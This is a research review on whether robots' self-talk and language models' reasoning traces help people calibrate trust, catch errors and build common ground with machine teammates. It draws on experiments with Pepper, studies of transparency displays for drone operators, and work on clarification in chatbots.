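Studies of language models have larger samples and more reliable measures, but their evidence is indirect because participants read about problems a model has already solved instead of working beside a machine that is about to act. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning, with 50 participants recruited through classes at Oregon State University.

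GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering in all six formats. The researchers kept 27 problems that it got right every time, so that no format would look better just because it led to more correct answers. Each participant worked on one kind of problem and saw every format in random order. To test error detection, the researchers planted one mistake in some of the traces, such as a wrong sum or a premise that contradicted the question. Participants then had to say which step, if any, was wrong.

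| Format | Located the mistake | False alarms on correct traces | Chosen as most helpful overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3 people |
| Step by step | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 11 people |
| Majority vote among five attempts | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 0 people |
| Plan, then solution | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 13 people |
| Series of smaller questions | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 11 people |
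| Template from similar problems | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 7 people |

The figures for locating a mistake include only the cases in which participants named a step. In more than 90% of the flawed traces in every format, participants either named a step or said they could not decide, so noticing that something might be wrong was easy. Locating the mistake was harder, and plain step-by-step reasoning worked best. Participants also found this format easiest to understand and said they would be most willing to rely on it.

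More people chose the plan-then-solution format as the most helpful, even though it led them to the wrong step almost half the time. Lim and colleagues see a conflict between what people prefer and what helps them, and the evidence for this format supports them. Their other example is weaker. Participants most often said the series of smaller questions made errors easiest to locate, and the researchers point out that it produced the most false alarms. But it also exposed real mistakes nearly as well as the step-by-step format, and the difference in false alarms is only three responses. With so few judgements per format, only the larger gaps deserve much weight.

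Another part of the study comes closer to testing whether readers understood the model's reasons. Participants had to pick the step that led most directly to the answer. Lim and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (complete). The scores ran from 0.11 for templates to 0.37 for the majority vote, with 0.30 for step-by-step reasoning. Some traces may have had several equally important steps, but the traces averaged fewer than four steps, so participants had few to choose from. Two teammates could read the same short explanation and disagree about which step decided the answer.

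These results have limits even as evidence about reading. All the traces came from one model, and the formats differed in length and wording as well as structure. The mistakes were planted, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot. The factual problems had planted mistakes in only two of the six formats, so the comparison was not perfectly even. Lim and colleagues also do not claim that the traces show how GPT-5 reached its answers. Finding the faulty step in an argument is useful whether or not the argument drove the decision, but it doesn't necessarily help the reader predict what the model will do next.

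The study also lacked a group that saw no reasoning for any problem. *Explaining Too Much?*, a preregistered study by Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, included one. They gave 559 people ten reasoning problems in the style of the American law-school admission test. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw the full trace before the answer, and another saw the answer with a summary of the trace beside it. People who saw the summary, which is what many commercial chatbots show, performed about as well as people who saw only the answer.

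A spoken trace would probably be harder to use than a written one, because a listener has to remember what the robot said, while Lim and colleagues' participants could go back and compare steps. But a listener can interrupt the robot to ask a question, which readers of a fixed trace could not do.

### Guessing the next move

None of these experiments asked people to predict what the system would do next. The Naples puzzle would have suited such a test because the robot never had more than six moves to choose from. The researchers could have paused the display now and then and asked which cube the robot would move, and where. One group would have heard the robot consider its options, and another would have watched a silent robot. The robot would have needed different lines, though, since "I am getting better" gives no clue to its next move.

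Belcamino and colleagues came closer when they asked 14 people to work out the dietary robot's intent from its inner speech. The participants had no other information, so their answers can show whether inner speech conveys the robot's intent, but not whether it adds anything to what people learn from watching the robot work and hearing its ordinary replies.

The only direct evidence that overt self-talk helps people understand a robot's intent is a handful of ratings. The better argument is that the content of the self-talk helps people predict what the robot will do. A partner who had heard Pepper mention its etiquette rule at the lunch table should be able to predict that it would also object to a napkin in the glass, but would give way if told to go ahead. These studies did not test whether listeners learn to make such predictions, or whether they make them better than people who only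 watch.

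## Does hearing the deliberation calibrate trust, or only raise it?

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. One person sees only the answers, and another also hears the AI's reasoning. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Answers only | Answers and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 70 | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 30 | 12 | 27 |
| Good decisions, out of 100 | 78 | 71 |

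The person who heard the reasoning trusted the AI more but made worse decisions. A good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Accepting every answer would have produced 70 good decisions, so this person was barely judging the answers. Overreliance, meaning accepting wrong advice, more than doubled.

Trusting the AI the right amount overall isn't enough either. Someone who accepted 70 answers at random would match the AI's reliability exactly but make only 58 good decisions, because they would turn down 21 right answers and catch just 9 of the 30 errors. The trust has to go to the right answers. In symbols, the share of good decisions is

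*G* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

Here *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, *a* is the share of right answers the person accepts, and *b* is the share of wrong answers the person accepts. If the reasoning raises *a* and *b* by the same amount *d*, then *G* changes by (2*p* − 1)*d*. So when an AI is right more than half the time, even an indiscriminate increase in trust improves decisions. If the AI is right 70% of the time, raising both acceptance rates by ten percentage points adds four good decisions per hundred. The reasoning did harm in the example because it raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 50. The formula assumes that rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one are equally bad, which would be a poor assumption for a robot that hands over surgical instruments.

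To tell whether self-talk calibrates trust, researchers need to know what people accept from the system when it is right and when it is wrong. Most have instead asked people to rate their trust.

### A talking robot with a control group

The main controlled test of overt self-talk is the 2023 experiment by Pipitone and colleagues in Palermo. The 51 participants, mostly engineering and psychology students, had never met a robot in person. Because of the pandemic, they used a tablet to set a virtual table with the robot Pepper. They could drag a utensil into place themselves or have Pepper move it by picking a request from a list. Pepper always responded in short, formal outer speech. It also talked to itself for 33 participants, but not for the other 18.

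Participants filled in questionnaires before and after meeting Pepper, 15 days apart. One covered trust, and another covered how human-like, lively, likeable, intelligent and safe the robot seemed. The *p*-values below are for tests of whether the change differed between the groups.

| Measure | With self-talk | Without self-talk | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0–100) | 65.6 to 74.5 | 67.8 to 76.4 | 0.94 |
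| Animacy (1–5) | 3.20 to 3.76 | 3.46 to 3.51 | 0.02 |
| Intelligence (1–5) | 3.89 to 4.18 | 4.16 to 4.02 | 0.04 |
| Human-likeness (1–5) | 2.67 to 3.28 | 2.78 to 2.98 | 0.11 |
| Likeability (1–5) | 4.07 to 4.29 | 4.03 to 4.10 | 0.43 |
| Safety (1–5) | 3.91 to 3.97 | 3.98 to 3.98 | 0.81 |

Trust rose by 8.9 points when Pepper talked to itself and by 8.6 when it didn't. Meeting Pepper seems to have made people trust it more, but neither hearing its self-talk nor how often participants talked to themselves in daily life made a detectable difference. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Judging by the spread of the scores, Pepper's self-talk could have raised or lowered trust by about six points without the researchers detecting it.

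Pepper did come across as livelier and more intelligent when it talked to itself. These two results are less reliable than they look from their *p*-values, because the researchers tested six measures and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The control group also started with higher ratings on both measures, so its ratings had less room to rise.

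The groups were less comparable than planned. Many people in the control group dropped out after the first questionnaire. Those who stayed were about 22 years old on average and mostly men, while the self-talk group averaged about 27 and was evenly split between men and women. People who come back for a second session may also be the ones who like robots, which could have raised the control group's scores.

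### What the self-talk added

Pepper was not deliberating in this experiment. To make sure everyone heard the same things, the researchers numbered each event on the tablet, and each number triggered a stored sentence, which triggered the next one.

Suppose a participant named Bill asks for the knife on the left of the plate. Pepper wonders aloud whether Bill doesn't know the etiquette rule or is testing it. Then it asks him, in outer speech, whether he really wants to break the rule. If he says yes, it remarks to itself, "I don't want to disappoint him..." and tells him it will do as he wishes. If he says no, Pepper reminds itself to be careful because knives are dangerous, then remembers that it is a robot and the knife can't hurt it.

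The question about breaking the rule was part of the outer speech, which both groups heard. Bill would therefore have learned that the rule existed, and that Pepper would bend it, even if Pepper had not talked to itself. The self-talk mostly showed him Pepper's personality. Pipitone and colleagues mention that Pepper often made ironic and sarcastic comments. It also used a different voice with a doubling effect, stopped gesturing, and turned the lights in its eyes and shoulders from white to rainbow colours.

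The lack of an effect on trust is weak evidence about transparency, because the control robot was already fairly transparent. The gain in liveliness may have come from the jokes or the colour-changing lights rather than from the robot revealing its reasoning.

Pipitone and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of an effect on trust. One is that the novelty of meeting a robot for the first time may have masked the small difference between the two versions. This is possible, but novelty did not mask the difference in liveliness, and final trust scores of around 75 out of 100 left room for one group to score higher.

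Pipitone and colleagues' other explanation, that participants had nothing at risk, is more convincing. Lee and See's definition of trust involves uncertainty and exposure to harm, and misplacing a fork on a tablet harms no one. Pipitone and colleagues suggest adding competition to the task, but higher stakes alone would not show whether trust was calibrated. Pepper's remarks always followed the etiquette, so participants had no bad advice to resist, and the researchers did not measure how much participants relied on Pepper.

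### The same group, two years earlier

The Palermo researchers had already published preliminary results in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Trust and Anthropomorphic Cues in Human-Robot Cooperation* (Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues, 2021). Trust rose from 65.7 to 68.9 among 27 people who had heard the self-talk, and the researchers took this as a sign that inner speech influences trust. They had no control group yet because the pandemic had slowed recruitment. They acknowledged that simply interacting with the robot might explain the increase, and the control group's later scores suggest that it does.

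Most of the averages from these 27 people almost match those of the 33 people in the 2023 self-talk group. Trust at the start was 65.7 in one group and 65.6 in the other, and animacy at the end was 3.78 and 3.76. This suggests the two groups are largely the same people. If so, chance did not decide who heard the self-talk, because the researchers had not yet recruited anyone for the control group. Pipitone and colleagues nevertheless describe the assignment in the 2023 study as random.

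The two papers report different final trust scores, 68.9 in 2021 and 74.5 in 2023. If the later group included all 27 people from 2021, the six newcomers must have averaged about 99.5 out of 100, but the spread of the 2023 scores is too narrow for that. The researchers may have scored the questionnaire differently or tested different people, but neither paper explains the gap. The difference matters because, by the 2021 figures, the self-talk group's trust rose only 3.2 points, compared with 8.6 for the control group.

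Readers can easily misunderstand these results. In the abstract of the 2023 paper, Pipitone and colleagues say that self-talk could enhance trust, then report the changes in animacy and intelligence without mentioning that trust rose equally in both groups. Designers of newer robots still cite the study, including Belcamino and colleagues in their papers on JANUS and the dietary robot. Someone could truthfully cite it to say that people trusted Pepper more after hearing it think aloud, even though trust rose just as much without the self-talk.

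### Explanations before reasoning traces

People worried that explanations might raise trust without improving judgement before reasoning models existed. Earlier explanation tools mostly explained a fixed prediction, for instance by scoring how much each input contributed to it. A bank employee might have learned that an applicant's income counted in favour of a loan and a missed payment counted against it.

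The findings from that period are mixed. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of them. It cites a 2021 cybersecurity study by Chen, Mishler and Hu on the danger that explanations make people accept more incorrect advice, and a 2023 paper by Vasconcelos and colleagues whose title states that explanations can reduce overreliance. These results are compatible, because an explanation can expose a mistake that the user would have missed or make a mistake look well considered.

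Putting the explanation into a conversation does not remove the danger. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by He and colleagues in which people decided on loan applications with an AI's help. When the explanations came through dialogue, people felt that they understood the AI better and trusted it more than with traditional explanations, but they also relied on it too much. Of all the work on explanations, this experiment is the closest to the invented example, and it suggests that talking with a machine will not calibrate trust by itself.

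Language models then changed the explanations users get from a score for each input to paragraphs that read like somebody thinking. Sun et al. and Cox et al. both tested how people respond to this kind of text, but they used rationales shown with an answer, so their evidence on self-talk is indirect.

### One confident sentence

Sun and colleagues had 68 people, recruited online, check simple facts with a language model's help. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The model answered no and gave a rationale. The sound version of the rationale placed Miami in Florida, on the Atlantic. The flawed version placed it in California, then stated that the city is on the Atlantic and reached the same answer.

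Some rationales ended with a sentence expressing confidence in the reasoning, some with a hesitant one, and some with neither. Each participant saw all six combinations. The researchers also split participants into three groups. One group got the rationale immediately, one got it after a short delay, and one got it only if they pressed a button.

| | Accepted the answer | Trust in the information (1–5) |
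|---|---|---|
| Sound rationale | 94% | 4.09 |
| Flawed rationale | 86% | 3.81 |
| Confident sentence | 96% | 4.14 |
| No such sentence | 91% | 3.97 |
| Hesitant sentence | 84% | 3.75 |
| Rationale shown immediately | 89% | 3.92 |
| Rationale after a delay | 95% | 3.91 |
| Rationale on request | 88% | 4.03 |

People noticed flawed reasoning and trusted it less. But changing the last sentence from hesitant to confident shifted acceptance by 12 percentage points, while fixing the reasoning shifted it by only 8. The researchers had attached confident and hesitant sentences to both sound and flawed rationales, so the last sentence did not indicate whether the reasoning was sound. The timing of the rationale made no significant difference, although the groups, with 22 or 23 people in each, may have been too small to detect an effect.

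Many participants said they used the rationale to check the model's logic and decide how far to trust it, and Sun and colleagues conclude that rationales help calibrate trust. The results only partly support this. Participants' trust did follow the quality of the reasoning, but the flaws were only in the rationales, and the answers stayed the same. A participant who rejected the correct claim that Miami is not on the West Coast, because the rationale had misplaced the city, had good reason to be suspicious but was still wrong. Because none of the answers were wrong, the experiment could not measure overreliance.

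The experiment by Sun and colleagues also doesn't show whether people are better off with a rationale than without one. Every participant received a rationale or could open one, so the experiment did not test their claim that flawed rationales reduced trust more than showing no rationale did. The questions were also easy. Most people know where Miami is, and they may have accepted the answer despite the bad reasoning because they didn't need the rationale. A partner who hears a robot reason about something unfamiliar has less knowledge to check it against, and might rely more on how sure it sounds.

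### Thinking made for display

Cox and colleagues showed people "thinking" that had no influence on the chatbot's answer. Their 234 participants each told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and about a situation that had upset them. Before answering, the chatbot showed 80 of them a statement that it aimed to give expert guidance based on reliable knowledge, and showed another 77 a statement that it aimed to be empathetic and non-judgemental. The remaining 77 saw no thinking.

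GPT-4o wrote both the thinking and the advice, but from separate instructions, and the advice instructions were the same for everyone. Someone who felt guilty about neglecting their parents might read thinking that mentioned evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies, then advice to set aside regular time for calls.

| | Expert thinking | Empathetic thinking | No thinking |
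|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 71.6 | 65.4 | 61.7 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.22 | 4.71 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.58 | 5.29 | 5.19 |

People who saw the expert thinking gave the chatbot almost ten points more for understanding and trust than people who saw none (*p* = 0.03). Ratings of its competence did not differ significantly. Only one of the four questions in the understanding and trust score was about trust. The other three were about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, so the higher score may mostly mean that people felt understood.

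Cox and colleagues had instructed the model to write a statement about reliable knowledge, and it did so without consulting any sources. Yet one participant said the display confirmed that the chatbot's information came from what it considered reliable sources. Anyone who followed the advice more readily for this reason trusted it more than was justified. The researchers did not record whether people followed the advice or how good it was, so they can't say whether the extra trust led to worse decisions.

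The thinking also stayed on the screen for five seconds before the advice appeared. Several people took the pause as a sign of care, and one said it helped them trust that the chatbot was taking its time to answer seriously. Since the group without thinking did not see this five-second display, some of the difference between the groups may come from the wait. Pepper's long pause before handing over a napkin could work in the same way, at least until the partner grows impatient.

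### Seeming human and seeming trustworthy

Geraci and colleagues expected self-talk to raise trust partly by making a robot seem more like a person. In these experiments, trust did not rise along with human-likeness. Pepper's self-talk made it seem livelier, but people who heard it did not trust the robot more than the control group did. In the chatbot study, people who saw the empathetic thinking rated the chatbot significantly warmer than people who saw no thinking, but did not score significantly higher on understanding or trust. The expert thinking raised understanding and trust but not warmth.

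Some participants who saw the empathetic thinking compared the chatbot to a friend and called it "real" or "human", and one was willing to accept its suggestion because of the empathy it had expressed. Others found the same thinking patronising or fake. Some expected more personal advice after reading the caring thoughts and were disappointed to get the same neutral suggestion as everyone else. If a warm display attracts some users and puts off others, the average can hide both reactions.

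What a machine talks about may matter more than whether it sounds human. Pipitone and colleagues cite an experiment by Javaid and colleagues in which a robot that explained its choices during joint work gained more trust and seemed livelier, more likeable and more intelligent. An explanation gives the partner a basis for judging the choice, while a joke about knives gives none and the expert thinking in the chatbot study only appeared to give one.

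### What an operator needs to see

Researchers who design displays for people supervising military robots have measured reliance more directly. Their agents showed text, icons and charts on a screen and did not talk to themselves, so this evidence about inner speech is also indirect. But the operators had to act on an agent's suggestions during the task, which is closer to working with Pepper than reading a rationale is.

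Much of this research uses the situation awareness-based agent transparency model. Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, explain it and review the experiments. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into perceiving things, understanding them, and projecting what will happen next. The transparency model lists what an agent should show to support each of these:

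1. its current state, goals and plans
2. its reasoning, including the constraints it is taking into account
3. its predictions, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain it is

One of the agents in these experiments was a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. At the first level, it would show that it was heading for a meeting point. At the second, it would show that saving time was the main reason for its route. At the third, it would show when it expected to arrive and how much of its resources it would have used. The levels are independent, so a designer can show any of them without the others. Pepper's talk at the lunch table covered the first two levels but very little of the third. For example, it never said how likely it was to drop the napkin.

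### Accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment that comes closest to measuring calibration. College students directed a team of unmanned vehicles on simulated missions. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and a second as a backup, and the student chose which to carry out. The agent's recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

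Every student did eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the agent's plan, another added its reasoning, and the fullest also added its predictions and their uncertainty. According to Chen and colleagues, students were best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones with the fullest display, and also said they trusted the agent more. So trust and calibration can rise together, unlike in the invented example.

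Chen and colleagues describe how seeing the reasoning could produce this result. Suppose an agent indicates that it based a plan on three constraints, and the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. The operator can then see why the plan is worse than it looks and tell the agent to ignore that constraint, whereas the plan alone would have seemed plausible.

This advantage depends on the kind of mistake. The students could catch the agent's errors because they had information that its plan did not reflect. If an agent had all the relevant facts but calculated badly, an operator would have to check its work, which is harder and slower. For example, Pepper's partner at the table could catch a mistake because they know that a guest is left-handed, but they would have to check Pepper's calculations to notice that it had misjudged how far its arm can reach.

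In this experiment, the additional information increased neither response times nor workload. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface. The fullest display again produced the best performance without increasing workload, but people took significantly longer to respond. In an earlier study of target classification, Helldin and colleagues found that showing a system's uncertainty improved trust and accuracy but slowed decisions and increased workload. Spoken self-talk would probably take more time than a display, since a listener can't skim it.

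Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues with the supply-carrying robot, in which people had to answer questions about what it would do next. None of the self-talk studies included such a test. People did better, and trusted the robot more, when the display included the robot's predictions than when it showed only its plans, or its plans and the main reason for them. The improvement in their answers is less impressive than it sounds, because the display had in effect given them the answers. Still, the result suggests that a partner who needs to know what a robot will do next may learn more from hearing its predictions than its reasons.

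### When uncertainty helps

The operator studies and the fact-checking study seem to conflict on how expressing uncertainty affects trust. Sun and colleagues found that a hesitant sentence lowered trust. Chen and colleagues argue that showing uncertainty can raise trust in an unreliable agent, because operators come to believe it knows its limits.

The difference may have arisen because the operators saw uncertainty about particular predictions, which could help them decide which plans to examine more closely. The fact-checkers saw a general statement of doubt unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. They would have done best to ignore it, but they had no way of knowing that. A robot that says "I'm not sure" only when it is more likely to be wrong gives its partner a reason to look again, but the partner will check the wrong things if designers add the phrase to make the robot sound modest.

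Even among the operator studies, the results for trust are inconsistent. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science organisation, compares the early experiments. It reports that Mercado and colleagues found trust increased only when the display included uncertainty, while Selkowitz and colleagues found that showing the agent's reasoning increased trust and adding uncertainty didn't increase it further. Adding uncertainty also made one interface seem easier to use and another seem harder. Bhaskara concludes that some transparency generally improves performance, but that the highest level is not always the best and nobody had established how much transparency to provide or what kind.

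### Dense fog ahead

Two experiments by Wright and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues also review, give the clearest warning against using trust ratings to measure success. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks, and an agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change of route. One version of the agent gave only the recommendation, another added a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", and a third also gave the age of the information, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour".

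In the first experiment, participants knew about their original route but had no information about the new one. Those given only the reason chose routes better and were less complacent, meaning less inclined to go along with RoboLeader without checking, and their workload did not increase. When participants were also told the age of the report, the benefit disappeared, and they performed about as badly as those given no reason.

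Both groups that performed worse said they trusted RoboLeader more. If the researchers had collected only trust ratings, they would have picked the wrong design. Good reasons can lower trust by giving people something to question, and calibrating trust in an agent that makes mistakes may require this.

Chen and colleagues suspect that people found the extra detail ambiguous. An hour-old report of fog might mean that the fog has since cleared or that it has thickened. A busy operator who can't tell which is true may give up and accept the recommendation. Pepper can cause a similar problem when it goes on retrieving related facts long after its partner has heard the one that matters. The additional facts may be true and still make the useful one harder to use.

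In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and hearing a reason no longer helped. People who described themselves as prone to complacency performed worse than the others when RoboLeader gave reasons, but not when it gave none. The reasons seem to have hurt these people more than they helped anyone else. Someone who already has information about both routes can judge the recommendation without RoboLeader's help, and a reason may mainly give them an excuse to stop checking.

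## What must a conversation add to build common ground?

To build common ground, the knowledge that partners share and know they share, people need to be able to ask a machine questions and tell it whether they understood. Overt self-talk gives them more information about the machine but doesn't let them do either. For example, an operator who reads "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour" needs to know whether the fog has lifted, and the quickest way to find out is to ask.

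Clark and Brennan divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, a speaker says something for a partner to consider. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence of having understood, and the speaker registers it. In one recorded conversation, Alan asked Barbara whether she and her husband had a car. She replied "have a car?", he confirmed with "yeah", and she answered no. By Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had not succeeded in asking his question when he first spoke, because Barbara had not understood it.

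### A drone thinks aloud

Suppose a drone is helping to find a missing hiker in a valley with a road bridge and a footbridge. It says to itself aloud, "The wind is rising, so I'll search around the bridge first, then the ridge." The operator hears every word but assumes it means the road bridge, so she sends the ground team to the footbridge. The drone flies to the footbridge too, and nobody searches the road bridge.

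The operator now has a false belief and no reason to doubt it. The drone knows only what is stored where its planning software can use it, and it has stored only that it spoke. Clark and Brennan list four states a listener might be in, and the drone cannot tell which one the operator is in. She may not have noticed the remark, may have noticed it without catching the words, may have heard the words without understanding them, or may have understood.

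More self-talk might not help. The drone could have said "footbridge" if its designers had foreseen the confusion, but they can't foresee every misunderstanding. If the drone describes everything in full, people will struggle to find the useful details.

### The same plan in a conversation

Now suppose the drone can listen. When it announces its plan, the operator asks, "The road bridge?" It answers, "No, the footbridge." She says, "Footbridge, then ridge. I'll send the ground team to the road bridge." The drone replies, "Ground team to the road bridge," and turns towards the footbridge.

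| Step | What the operator knows | What the drone knows |
|---|---|---|
| The drone presents its plan | It will search near a bridge, probably the road bridge | It has spoken |
| The operator checks | She may have the wrong bridge | She heard the plan but may have the wrong bridge |
| The drone repairs the misunderstanding | It means the footbridge | It has corrected her, but she may not have heard |
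| The operator confirms and adds her own plan | She has the drone's plan right, but it may not have registered hers | She has its plan right, and the ground team will cover the road bridge |
| The drone confirms and sets off | It has registered her plan and is carrying out its own | She has heard its confirmation, unless she objects |

The operator got an answer to her question, and the drone learned from the question which word had caused the trouble. In her reply, she also told the drone where the ground team was going, which it could not have worked out by deliberating.

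If every confirmation needed another confirmation, the conversation would never end. Clark and Brennan point out that some evidence of understanding needs no reply, such as continued attention or a relevant next step like answering the question or, here, flying to the right bridge. People also settle for understanding that is good enough for their purpose. If the valley has only one ridge, an operator might let "the ridge" pass without checking.

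Partners can show that they have understood without speaking. If the operator had silently drawn the ground team's route on a map the drone could read, the drone could have seen that both were heading for the footbridge and raised the problem. Overhearing can therefore be enough when the machine can see the listener's response and use it.

Real conversation is not always as orderly as the table. *Reconsidering Common Ground* describes difficulties in applying Clark's model to talk recorded during abdominal surgery. The model is most useful here as a checklist of what a machine must be able to do, rather than a script for every exchange.

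### What teammates owe each other

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extends Clark's ideas from conversation to teamwork, then applies them to the design of automation. Klein and colleagues say a joint activity, such as a relay race or driving in traffic, requires partners who intend to work together and whose actions depend on each other. Two researchers who each write half of a paper and join the halves at the end are working in parallel rather than jointly.

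Klein and colleagues argue that partners in a joint activity must meet three requirements:

- **They must be predictable to each other.** Each needs a reasonable idea of what the other will do, how long it will take and how hard it will be.
- **They must keep their common ground in repair.** They remind each other of things, report changes the other could not see, watch for signs that their understandings have drifted apart, and correct them.
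- **They must be open to direction.** Each can change what the other is doing when conditions or priorities change.

Self-talk helps mostly with the first requirement, and only by making the drone easier for the operator to predict. The drone also has to predict the operator. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, similarly argue that people need to see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and also be able to redirect it easily. If a drone narrated its whole search but took no corrections, its operator could see it making a mistake but could not stop it.

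The three requirements rest on what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to support the joint activity. In their example, Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice's car. Alice has to drive more slowly than usual and avoid running lights. If she turns down several side streets, Bob may decide that she is lost and give up. If he takes a wrong turn, she may think he has recognised the way and drive off. Each therefore has to tell the other before leaving the convoy. Likewise, a drone with a low battery has to notify its partners before turning back, even if turning back is plainly right.

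Receiving a message is only the start of grounding it. Klein and colleagues describe a ladder on which the recipient has to attend to the message, perceive its content, understand it and act on it. Evidence for a higher rung is also evidence for the lower ones, so an appropriate action suggests that the recipient read and understood the message. A receipt showing that a message reached the operator's screen doesn't show that she read it. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, by Klein, Woods and colleagues, mentions a stronger signal, in which the recipient sends back some version of what the message meant, as the operator does when she says "Footbridge, then ridge."

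Sometimes partners have no shared word for the thing they need to discuss. Cardier (2024), in *Communicating Unnamable Risks*, imagines a rescue robot that finds an unconscious man under bricks, with water pooling around him. The robot has no category for the water. It tells its controller that the water is like a flood but covers too small an area, and like a tide but isn't connected to an ocean or river. The controller asks what is nearby, learns that the water is touching a pipe, and names it "pipe water". She then tests the term by asking whether pipe water would be a risk near electrical wires.

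Cardier's tests check more than whether a robot can repeat a term, since a robot could repeat "pipe water" perfectly and still treat it as harmless. She proposes this method without testing it on a working robot. A current language model could probably describe a burst pipe without help, but it could still attach the wrong meaning to a new term, so the controller would need to test its understanding.

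### Flying with a synthetic pilot

Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir, Nancy Cooke and colleagues studied how well an artificial teammate communicates during a shared task. Their teams flew a simulated drone to photograph targets on the ground, communicating by text. A navigator planned the route, a pilot controlled the drone's height and speed, and a photographer adjusted the camera. For each target, the navigator had to give the pilot the details, the pilot and photographer had to agree on a suitable height and speed, and the photographer had to tell the others when the picture was good enough to move on.

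The group's 2018 paper, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, reports an experiment in which the navigator and photographer were always people but the pilot varied. Ten teams had an inexperienced human pilot, ten had a synthetic pilot built on ACT-R (the software behind Pepper's first self-talk), and ten had an experimenter who knew the task and practised good coordination.

Teams with the synthetic pilot matched teams of novices in overall mission performance but processed targets less efficiently. Teams with the experimenter generally did best. The synthetic pilot could evidently fly the drone well enough for its teams to match the novices, so its weakness may have been in coordination.

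In a 2017 paper, *Team situation awareness within the context of human-autonomy teaming*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke examined the messages. They distinguished pushing information (volunteering it before anyone asks) from pulling it (asking for it). Teams with the synthetic pilot did less of both than all-human teams. Teams that pushed more information tended to understand the situation better and perform better.

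This correlation does not prove that volunteering information improved performance, since a team that is doing well may have more time to keep its members informed. The experimenter also had more experience as well as better communication habits, and people may volunteer less to a machine than to a person. Still, timing clearly matters in this task, because a pilot who hears about a height restriction just before reaching the target can adjust, while one who has to ask may already have flown past.

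A machine that thinks aloud volunteers a lot of information, but it doesn't select it according to what its teammates need. If the synthetic pilot had narrated every change of speed, the photographer would have had to pick out the one that affected the next picture. To volunteer the right information at the right moment, a machine needs some record of what its partners already know and are about to do.

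### Do language models check?

Language models write far more fluently than the synthetic pilot did, but fluency does not make them check whether they have understood. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared logs of people using chatbots built on OpenAI's models with conversations in which a person played the assistant. Another language model labelled the turns, and its labels agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on a sample.

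| | Language model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User turns that clarify something | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant turns that clarify something | 2% | 2% |
| User turns that correct a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| Assistant turns that say more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User follow-ups for each assistant follow-up | 15.6 | 1.7 |

Shaikh and colleagues report that language models were three times less likely than their human users to initiate clarification. People playing the assistant clarified no more often than the models did, but they asked many more follow-up questions relative to their users, and their users had to correct far fewer misunderstandings. Some of this gap may come from the tasks, since the conversations with human assistants came from a separate dataset, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that differences between the datasets make direct comparison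 difficult.

Misunderstandings also clustered. In one set of chatbot logs, 12% of conversations began with a turn that signalled a problem, and after such a turn there was a 30% chance that the next one would too. An early failure may cause later ones, although some requests are probably harder to understand throughout.

The same researchers built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 real opening requests. A model scores a point for asking a question when a request calls for one, and for answering when it doesn't. The models averaged 23%. They correctly handled 96% of the requests that needed no question, but only about 2% of those that did. One small model's score rose to 54% when it was given an instruction to ask whenever a separate program predicted that a question was needed. This suggests the model could ask questions but usually didn't without prompting.

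The scores are uncertain. The same program predicted how users would continue and decided which requests needed a clarifying question, and it was only moderately accurate. One request in the clarification category was "What causes tailbone pain?", which many people would be happy to have answered directly. The models tested included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have replaced, so the 2% figure may no longer hold.

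*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares people and language models in a building task. When an instruction contained an unclear reference, such as "the previous one", the human builders rarely asked what it meant. They usually guessed and carried on, and a clarification was sometimes needed later. Language models sometimes asked. Guessing is reasonable when a partner can see a misplaced block and correct it at once, but less so for a drone that will be out of sight for ten minutes.

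### The cost of feeling understood

AI assistants have begun to ask more questions before they answer, and this has a side effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Each person received three answers that the researchers had prepared in advance, two of which broke a stated requirement.

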